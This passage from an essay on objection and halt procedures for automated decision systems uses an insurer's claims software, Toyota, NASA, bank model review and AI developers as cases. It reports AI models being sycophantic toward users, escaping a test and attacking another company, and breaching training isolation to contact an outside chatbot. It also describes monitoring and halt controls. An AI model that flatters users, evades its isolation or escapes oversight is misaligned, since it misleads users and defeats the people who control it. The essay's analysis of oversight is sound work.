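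Answering doubts takes staff time. If forty reviewers each report two doubts a month and each doubt takes three hours, the work takes 240 hours a month, or one and a half full-time jobs. Several reviewers will often report the same fault, so the investigator can combine their reports, but he should reply to each reviewer. If the insurer doesn't have enough staff to answer every doubt, it should say which kinds it will answer, because inviting reports and then ignoring them would teach the staff that reporting is futile.

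Anonymous reports are harder to reply to, though the insurer can issue a reference number that lets the sender look up the reply. But a report about one patient's claim will often identify the reviewer who handled it. Her protection then depends on how the insurer treats her, and on the law if it treats her badly.

Someone from outside the department can check whether the procedure works by picking ten doubts marked "answered" and asking the people who raised them what the answer was.

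## Giving objections the power to stop a system

A reviewer's objection is only advice unless someone can stop the system, or at least hold back the part in dispute. Without that power, she can receive a prompt and reasoned reply while the system carries on unchanged. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new version of its main model despite its own testers' doubts, then withdrew it within days.

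### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o, the model that wrote ChatGPT's answers. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model's answers were markedly sycophantic. As well as flattering users, they endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

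OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to launch a sycophantic model. Staff had run automated tests and safety checks, tried the model on a small number of users, and had experts talk to it in sessions they called "vibe checks". The automated results were generally good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. The company followed the users' response and launched the model, which it later called "the wrong call". The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the warning had been more specific, and that staff had a Slack channel for discussing the model's sycophancy.

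The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks favoured agreeable answers. The trial then measured ratings, preferences and usage, so a flattering model would have done well in it. A separate test for sycophancy could have shown whether the model was flattering users, but OpenAI had none in its launch process. A tester with the authority to delay the launch could have insisted on one.

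OpenAI already barred a model from launching if it failed certain safety tests, mostly about malicious users. It used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress, and it gave the experts' impressions no formal weight.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, and it has kept at least part of that promise, since it published sycophancy results when it released GPT-5 that August. The promise about blocking launches is harder to check, because outsiders would see little evidence of a launch that testers had prevented.

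Months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times story carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no extra security followed. This did not strictly break OpenAI's 2025 promise, which was about how models behave at launch. But the employees, like the testers, had no way to hold anything back while someone looked into their concern.

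### Who may object, who must answer and who can halt

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, and doesn't need proof or a solution to do so. A light comes on, and the team leader has until the car reaches the end of that work station, usually less than a minute, to deal with the problem and cancel the call. If he doesn't, the line stops. At the insurer, the software keeps running when a manager fails to respond to an objection.

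Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reports that each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically only one of those pulls stopped the line. Calling for help was therefore routine, and most calls barely disrupted production. But even Georgetown made an exception when faulty seats took too long to replace. Managers let the cars continue down the line and had the seats changed afterwards, while the unfinished cars filled a parking area.

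Some workers' advocates distrusted the cord. Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, who wrote for an American union audience in 1988, studied a California plant that Toyota ran with General Motors. They argued that when no one pulled the cord, managers concluded that the line had too many workers, and would speed it up or remove people until the calls resumed. If they were right, workers who pulled the cord were also showing managers how fast the line could run and with how few people.

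After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, investigators wanted NASA to give specialists the power to stop a launch. They recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body able to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a rule, the booster manager who waived his own launch constraint six times before Challenger's last flight would have needed the authority's approval for each waiver.

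NASA set up a version of this, then replaced it within about two years with technical authorities based largely at its field centres. Soon afterwards, in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam might still break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that a delay would create worse schedule pressure later. The two men did not appeal, since the crew could wait at the space station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, which is little evidence of who was right, but everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk.

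The main evaluation of the first version is a 2005 simulation in which Nancy Leveson and colleagues modelled how the authority might develop over time. They ran the model 200 times with different assumptions. In about three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk down for a long period. In the rest, it became effective quickly and then collapsed. For example, after a series of safe flights, managers may decide they can spare the authority's best engineers, and the programme then stops deferring to those who remain. The proportions depend on the assumptions, so they are not a forecast.

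The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets any employee file a differing professional opinion against one of its technical decisions. A panel of three reviews the opinion, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the places. A senior manager then decides in writing, and the employee can appeal to the top of the agency. Filing an opinion doesn't suspend the decision. In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should not run until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout the process. The panel may well have been right, but if Peck had been, the procedure would not have protected anyone while his objection was under review.

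Some NRC staff have also been afraid to use it. In a 2018 study of reprisals, the agency found employees who believed that a formal objection had led to lower appraisals or exclusion from work, and colleagues who had become wary of objecting as a result. These were perceptions from a small group, but they are enough to deter others.

In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on banks' use of statistical models. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They thought this depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Challengers would have stronger incentives if they were separate from the developers and their pay rewarded good criticism. Their influence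 would come from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior managers.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and defines it by expertise, independence, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The regulators add that the quality of a review depends more on its rigour than on where reviewers sit in the organisation. They also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use.

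The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance as too new and fast-changing. They plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change. For now, a bank that uses a language model to assess claims has to decide for itself how much power the model's critics should have.

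| | Who may object | Who must answer | Who can halt | Who pays for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's cord | Any worker on the line | The team leader, in under a minute | The worker, unless the leader cancels the call | The plant, in lost output |
| Independent technical authority, as recommended | Its own engineers | The programme that wants a waiver | The authority, by refusing the waiver | The programme's schedule; headquarters pays the engineers |
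| NRC differing professional opinion | Any employee | A panel, then a senior manager | Only managers; filing stops nothing | Usually nobody, since the decision stands meanwhile |
| Effective challenge in banks | Expert reviewers | The model's developers and users | Whoever the bank chooses | Usually the business that wants the model |

Toyota can let every worker stop the line because a stop is short and its effects are visible. A shuttle launch is harder to judge and much more expensive to delay, so the investigators let only a few experts stop one. An insurer could combine the two by letting any reviewer hold back a small group of claims and leaving larger holds to experts.

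### JPMorgan's London Whale

SR 11-7 was less than a year old when the American bank JPMorgan Chase showed how ineffective a model review can be. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The positions were so large that traders at other firms called the man behind them the London Whale. A task force at the bank and a US Senate subcommittee published long investigations in 2013.

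In January 2012 the office was exceeding its limit on value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. Its risk was large enough to put the whole bank over its limit as well, and senior executives raised the limit temporarily. The office was already developing a new model that would give a lower figure. Staff pressed the bank's Model Review Group to approve it, and the group did so at the end of the month. For 27 January the old model put the value at risk at $132 million and the new one put it at $66 million, which brought the office well within its limit without it having sold anything.

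The task force found some evidence that the reviewers rushed because of this pressure and were more willing to overlook flaws. They did little testing against past data. The man who built the model had never built one of this kind, and running it meant copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another. The reviewers asked the office to automate the process but approved the model before that was done. The office never finished the work, but the approval remained in place.

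One of the spreadsheets also contained an error. To measure how much a price had moved, it should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values. Instead it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every movement that went through this formula looked half as big as it was. The task force thought this had lowered the reported risk but could not say by how much, partly because the error may not have affected every position. The designers had intended some of the fall from $132 million to $66 million.

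The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion over the first three months of the year. The bank withdrew the new model in May, after the losses became public.

A better review might not have prevented those losses. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and found that managers had mostly ignored them or raised the limits. Even the trader had warned a superior in January that the positions were becoming frighteningly large. But the new model removed one of the few numbers that might have forced managers to discuss the risk.

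The 2026 guidance makes an exception for urgent business needs, and the office could have described its wish to end the breach as one. A bank that uses this exception should therefore not let the business that wants the model decide what counts as urgent. The regulators also exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic from their definition of a model. JPMorgan's calculation was statistical and would still count as a model, but a lender might argue that a fixed sum added to a model's price, like Zillow's add-on, is only arithmetic and needs no review.

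### Halts and staged reviews at AI developers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current safeguards. A model passes through three stages. In research, staff train and test it in isolation from the internet. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, with access to the company's messages and code. In external deployment, customers use it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that a safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI can stop training or hold back a release.

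The company has also built what it calls a Control Room for research. Once someone orders a halt, the models stop producing output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. As with Toyota's cord, work continues only while the safeguard is working.

An incident on 20 September suggests that the halt mechanism was not the slowest part of stopping a system. A model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the work went on for another two and a half hours, more than 250 times as long as a halt now takes. 日本時事新聞 doesn't report what took up the time. Staff may have been trying to understand what was happening, or to find someone willing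 to give the order. If they were looking for someone to give the order, the company would gain more from deciding in advance who may stop what than from a faster halt mechanism.

OpenAI has shown that it will halt important work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October to find the cause. In August it had already stopped part of its next model's training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that staff assessed workloads one at a time before letting them resume, and moved safety research to the secured systems first. With rivals so close behind, these halts are real sacrifices. But they came after incidents and alarms, while the two employees who had warned about monitoring months earlier achieved nothing.

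Any OpenAI employee may flag suspected model misbehavior, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Safety teams then sort the cases. The company aims to publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex ones take longer. An employee who argues for publishing a case and loses can appeal to senior leadership. By November, 日本時事新聞 reports, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group was settling such disagreements. These rights are useful, but they concern telling the public about past incidents. Neither account describes a right for an ordinary employee to halt a training run or a launch, or to get a written answer to an objection before one goes ahead.

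Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject them under the oversight of a board committee. The leaders who make that decision are also responsible for the release date. The policy also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a provision that had drawn criticism, according to Fortune (2025). A researcher's objection to an OpenAI model could therefore be overruled because of a rival's release.

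Other developers have halting rules too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists commitments to stop development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. A test result triggers these rules, so they would not have helped GPT-4o's testers, who had an impression but no test to support it. In its October 2024 policy, the AI company Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. This helps if the company breaks its own rules, but it helps less if the rules are too weak.

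In late September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document safety before continuing any training run of this kind. It described a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence, as a goal. Requiring this documentation would put the burden of proof back on the people who want to proceed.

Days later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny wrongdoing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that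 they worked within the norms of the time. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for that investigation. Balesni had dealt with outsiders on a separate project, which sought commitments from AI companies to ensure that their models could still be monitored. Wang says she opened a sensitive e-mail by accident and reported it within minutes.

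Outsiders cannot tell who is right from a short statement and a letter by three people defending themselves. A company has to be able to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets. But the researchers' complaint that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" could be justified even if the dismissals were, because employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid doing anything similar. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, so many were willing to take a public position. It is not yet known whether as many would do so after the dismissals.

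Barkett and colleagues propose a remedy that OpenAI's published rules only partly provide. They want companies to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing, and pass them up a line of management that is not under pressure to ship. Safety staff would be able to delay or halt a deployment, and the managers responsible for the deadline could not overrule them. In the disasters they studied, people had objected through the proper channels, but their objections were overruled under established procedures.

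### One objection to a claims system

Suppose the reviewer at the insurer has reported that the software may give too few days to hip patients who live alone. The manager responsible for the software confirmed this but decided to keep using it, because an update is due in the autumn. The reviewer thinks the insurer should stop using it for these patients now.

On a Monday she files a written objection. She names the use she wants stopped, which is much narrower than the whole system, and gives her evidence, twelve short stays among fifteen files. She will withdraw the objection if a blind check of 100 files finds a shortfall in fewer than five. Committing to this test before anyone knows the result makes it harder for the manager to dismiss her as someone who dislikes the software.

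By Tuesday evening an interim limit applies, and experienced nurses decide these claims without seeing the software's answer. The manager cannot lift the limit himself. The insurer agreed before launch that any reviewer could trigger a limit of this size. There are about 40 such claims a month, and if each takes 30 minutes by hand instead of six, the extra work is 16 hours. Halting the software for all 10,000 claims would add 4,000 hours, the work of 25 people, so the reviewer would have to persuade the chief medical officer to do that.

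The manager will object that claims decided by hand may miss the two-day promise. That is true, but it affects 0.4 per cent of claims. The insurer should leave these claims out of his department's speed figures and pay for the nurses from a central budget. Otherwise every objection will worsen his figures and use up his budget, and his staff will soon understand that he would prefer not to receive any.

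Two clinicians and an analyst from outside the claims department then do the review. The reviewer proposes one of the clinicians, as an NRC employee can. The three take 100 closed claims from hip patients who lived alone and 100 from similar patients who lived with someone, and decide from the notes how long each patient should have stayed. Suppose the software gave 34 patients in the first group and six in the second at least three days too few. Allowing for chance, the true rate in the first group is probably between 25 and 43 per cent. If both groups had come out at 34, the fault would be much wider than the reviewer thought, and the limit should be wider too.

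The manager has to reply by a deadline set when she filed, say three weeks from then. If he misses it, the limit stays. Like the answer to any doubt, his reply must include a decision and the evidence for it, and he attaches the review.

Suppose the manager accepts the finding but wants to keep using the software. The reviewer can appeal to the chief medical officer, whose bonus does not depend on how quickly the insurer settles claims, and then to a committee of the board. The manager can appeal in the same way if he loses. The committee may decide that the limit costs too much, as Griffin decided to fly the shuttle, but its members then accept the risk under their own names.

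The criteria for restart should be set before the developers present their solution, because people who have spent two months on an update tend to conclude that it meets the standard. The insurer might ask for 95 per cent confidence that the software now shortens fewer than 2 per cent of these stays. That takes about 150 correct decisions in a row, since the upper limit on the error rate after an unbroken run is roughly three divided by the number of decisions. At 40 claims a month, this would take nearly four months, so the developers should run the update on closed claims first and then alongside the nurses.

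A test that allows no errors is also harsh. If the updated software shortened 1 per cent of stays, well within the requirement, its chance of getting 150 in a row right would be 0.99^150, or about 22 per cent. The insurer can allow a few errors in a larger sample, but it has to choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed in advance. If the vendor replaces the model in the meantime, the limit should carry over to the new version until that version passes, because otherwise every update would cancel the objections to the previous version.

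### False alarms, slow decisions and captured reviewers

Many objections will be mistaken, but the insurer can work out how likely an objection must be to be right before acting on it is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the objection is right, *H* the monthly harm if it is right and nobody acts, and *C* the monthly cost of a temporary limit. The limit is worth imposing when *pH* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*H*.

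If an hour of a nurse's time costs $50, the limit on 40 claims costs $800 a month. Suppose that 20 patients a month go home too early if the reviewer is right, and that the insurer would pay $1,000 to prevent each case. *H* is then $20,000, and the limit is worthwhile if her objection has more than a 4 per cent chance of being right. The insurer could impose 20 such limits, find that only one was necessary, and still prevent more harm than the limits cost. Halting all 10,000 claims would cost $200,000, ten times *H*, so it would not be worthwhile even if she were certainly right. If staff can request only a complete halt, the insurer will therefore refuse almost every request, and it will often be right to do so.

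The calculation leaves out some costs. Nurses deciding claims by hand make mistakes too, and in some businesses even a short stop is dangerous. A reviewer might use limits to avoid software she finds irritating, and managers who have seen many false alarms may stop reading the objections. Each limit should expire once the independent review rejects it, unless someone brings new evidence. Reviewers who turn out to be wrong need the same protection as those who make a mistaken override.

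Slow decisions do more damage when the system keeps running, as Diablo Canyon did, than when an interim limit protects people. But if the limit has no end date and the manager loses nothing by waiting, because the nurses are coping and someone else is paying for them, he may leave the fault in place for years. The insurer can give him a reason to fix it by charging his department for the nurses from the fourth month, which is late enough not to punish him for receiving the objection.

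Capture, in which reviewers come to side with the people whose work they review, is harder to see. The members of JPMorgan's Model Review Group worked for the same bank as the traders and had reason to want them to succeed. At the insurer, a clinician on the review panel may hope for a job in claims, or may depend on the product team for data and come to share its view of what is reasonable. Reviewers with fewer ties to the product team are less likely to be captured, but they know less about the software and may miss problems a colleague would spot. Kroll and colleagues favour organisational rewards for what they call "curmudgeons (pathologically critical thinkers)". Such people may be less inclined to go along with the product team, but they would presumably also be harder to satisfy when the team is right.

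A panel that has rejected thirty objections in a row may be captured, or the objections may have been weak. The insurer can find out by testing the panel the same way it tests its reviewers. Someone outside the panel takes a fault that the insurer has already confirmed in an older version of the software, rewrites it as a new objection with fresh files, and submits it among the real ones. If the panel rejects it, the insurer should reopen the thirty earlier objections.

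## Using outside law when internal channels fail

A reviewer who has lost every appeal inside the insurer can still go to a regulator, a court, a legislator or a journalist. Her legal protection if she does depends on where she works and exactly what she reports. US government employees have some of the broadest protection, but one has spent more than five years trying to use it after objecting to an AI tool.

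### The Veterans Affairs claims tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) handles more than 1.5 million veterans' claims a year. In October 2020 a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technologist serving a limited term in a federal agency, joined the VA to help shorten the wait for disability decisions. The VA expected an AI tool called CAAPI to cut three to five days from each decision and save $1.5 million in labour. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes what happened when the fellow tested it.

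He found that the tool made wrong predictions and that his first data did not support the gains claimed for it, and he told his supervisor in March 2021. A larger analysis of 716,000 claims showed that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims. The VA approved a blog post about the problems, and he published it in April. But the VA then repackaged the tool with the same underlying model and put it back into use. In May he went to the chief technology officer.

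In July the VA withdrew the tool because it had concluded that the model probably did not reduce waiting times, a weaker conclusion than the fellow's. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed the fellow on 7 July, when his performance rating was "Fully Successful".

Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger to the O-rings when NASA's managers asked him to. The fellow did have a figure, drawn from several hundred thousand claims, but it still took him four months to get the tool withdrawn.

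He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears whistleblower cases from federal employees. Federal law protects employees who report, among other things, what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety (*Rough v. DVA*, Federal Circuit, 2025). The board dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction, so it never considered whether the VA had retaliated against him.

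On 22 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that dismissal. The employment lawyer Heelan explains in *MSPB Must Determine Jurisdiction Over IRA Claims On Face Of Complainant’s Allegations* that at this stage the board must rely on the employee's allegations and may not weigh the agency's version of the evidence. The judges found the fellow's allegations detailed and well supported on their face. Gross mismanagement requires an error so serious that reasonable people could not debate it, and the judges thought using an unmodified tool on live claims could plausibly meet that standard.

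The court did not decide whether the VA had retaliated. The fellow still has to prove that his reports contributed to his removal. Even if he does, the VA can win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have removed him anyway. In the Federal Circuit's *Sanicola v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2026), another VA employee made an initial case of retaliation but lost.

A concurring opinion warned that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting with ways to reduce its backlog. It added that the department "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns.

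More than five years passed between the fellow's removal and a ruling that the board must hear him. The insurer would make over 600,000 decisions in that time. His case now returns to a board strained by a surge in appeals, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). Winning may not guarantee a remedy either. GAO, Congress's audit agency, has argued that the VA's whistleblower office should monitor whether the department carries out its settlements in retaliation cases.

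A retaliation case can compensate the person who objected, but it doesn't correct the software. To seek a correction, a federal employee can make a disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that can require a department to investigate. This has worked for an ordinary administrative failure. After an employee reported a backlog of overdue refunds, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid nearly $20 million to more than 200,000 veterans, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Whistleblower disclosure leads to improvements in VA refund process* (2026). The average payment was $93.53, too little for most of those veterans to justify hiring a lawyer.

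VA staff have continued to take their doubts about automation outside the department. In July 2026 Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some employees were reporting incorrect information from claims technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). In November employees made similar complaints to a reporter (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*). The department's inspector general (VA OIG) has found legal errors in at least 2 per cent of automated rating decisions. Without a comparable figure for human decisions, this doesn't show that automation made things worse. But the VA OIG also found that the VA checked automated claims less rigorously than traditional ones, and that the faults lay in fixed rules, so the system would keep repeating them.

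### Who is protected, and for what

| Law | Status | Who can report | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | In force | Federal employees | Illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to the public |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety staff at companies that train the largest AI models | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
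| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Employees and many contractors, in any industry | Illegality, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force; has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers in public and private organisations | Breaches of EU law in listed areas |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, still awaiting a vote in August 2026 | People who work on AI | Illegality, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |

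SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If the insurer's software leads to 20 hip patients a month being sent home too early, it affects 240 people in a year, but no single incident comes close to that threshold. The insurer's reviewers cannot use the act in any case, because the insurer didn't train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

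New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

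A claims reviewer in New York would get more help from the state's general labour law, which is not specific to AI. She would need to reasonably believe that the shortened stays pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court might accept that belief if the fault affected every hip patient who lives alone, but reject it if the fault affected only one patient's claim.

Congress has considered a similar law for the whole country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal, mainly because it protects warnings about serious dangers that are not yet illegal.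 They give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might escape from a test, as they did in July 2026, and told the government. They write that it is unclear whether current law would protect that person. The bill as introduced also refers to dangers from the use of AI, so it might cover an insurer's staff.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover the reviewer only if she reported a breach of EU law in an area the directive lists. An employer with at least 50 workers must provide an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months, but workers may go straight to an authority instead. The AI Act's duties on human oversight do not yet bind her employer, but data protection is a listed area, and EU law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. If reviewers approve files that nobody has opened, she could report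 that now.

A private-sector employee should often report the rule her employer has broken rather than the software's error, because software can give a wrong answer without anyone breaking the law. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a licensed clinician, not software alone, to decide whether a health insurer may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The state's general labour law protects employees who report violations. A Californian reviewer might therefore have no protection if she reports that the software gives patients too few days, but she could have some if she reports that it is in effect refusing their claims. She should get legal advice before making either report, partly because her evidence consists of patients' records.

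### Disputed dismissals at xAI and OpenAI

The new laws mainly target AI developers, but it can be very hard to establish why a developer dismissed someone. Devin Kim, an engineer, joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, saying that xAI had fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), the suit alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and fired Kim just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

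Kim says he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". His lawyers may have chosen that wording because California's general law protects employees who report illegal acts, and SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job.

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said her departure was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

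In both disputes the dismissal came soon after an objection. That timing is consistent with retaliation, but a company may also have an unrelated reason for a dismissal, and outsiders can seldom tell the difference. Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the EU directive, once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. Under SB 53, the employee must show only that her report contributed to the decision. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

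Companies can also discourage a report before anyone makes it. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Someone checking the insurer should read its severance and confidentiality agreements, because a reviewer who has signed one may believe she cannot talk to a regulator, even where the law allows it.

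### Internal reports usually come first

Most employees who report misconduct outside their company have already reported it internally. The Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit that surveyed employees about misconduct at work, reported in 2012 that only about 18 per cent of those who reported misconduct took it outside their company, and that 84 per cent of those had first reported it internally. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2017 that about 83 per cent of the employees who had received its whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns internally or understood that their managers already knew.

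When a regulator contacts the insurer about a complaint, the insurer's managers should therefore look for the earlier version of it. They may find it in the doubts log, marked "answered". In a 2020 study of American companies, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that those whose staff used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and lower government fines in later years. Good management may explain both the reporting and the better outcomes, but the result gives managers no reason to want an empty log.

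Estimates of how often employees face retaliation for reporting misconduct vary widely. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 survey, 21 per cent of employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. In a 2010 study of large American corporate frauds by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 82 per cent of the named employees who had exposed a fraud said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The first figure includes people who mentioned a small problem to a friendly manager, while the second covers people who publicly accused their employer of fraud. Both rely on the employees' own accounts. A reviewer who reports one bad output probably faces a risk closer to the first figure, while one who publicly opposes a profitable system may face a risk closer to the second.

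### Putting the same cost on every rival

Protecting whistleblowers does not remove the competitive pressure. At $50 an hour, giving reviewers five more minutes to read each file costs the insurer about $4 a claim, and a rival that skips the reading can charge less. A rule that makes every insurer pay for the reading removes that advantage if someone enforces it.

The EU's AI Act attempts this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. An organisation that has reason to think the system presents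 a serious risk must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

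The list includes software that sets prices or assesses risk for life and health insurance, and software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, but it has gaps. A tool like the VA's could be covered, while a private insurer's software for deciding how long to pay for rehabilitation may not be, even though a mistake could hurt the patient just as much.

Article 26 requires the reviewer to have "authority" to oversee a system, which should include being able to depart from its output, but it is less clear about how much time she must have. An insurer could train its reviewers, give them an override button and still allow them only ninety seconds a file, unless a regulator treats time as part of the necessary support. Awareness of automation bias is not enough either, since the doctors in Pakistan scored worse after flawed advice even though they had been trained in AI.

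### Sharing errors as pilots do

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over their licences, took over collecting the reports. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA staff remove names and other identifying details, look for hazards and send out warnings. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, though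 not after an accident or a crime. The system has received more than two million reports.

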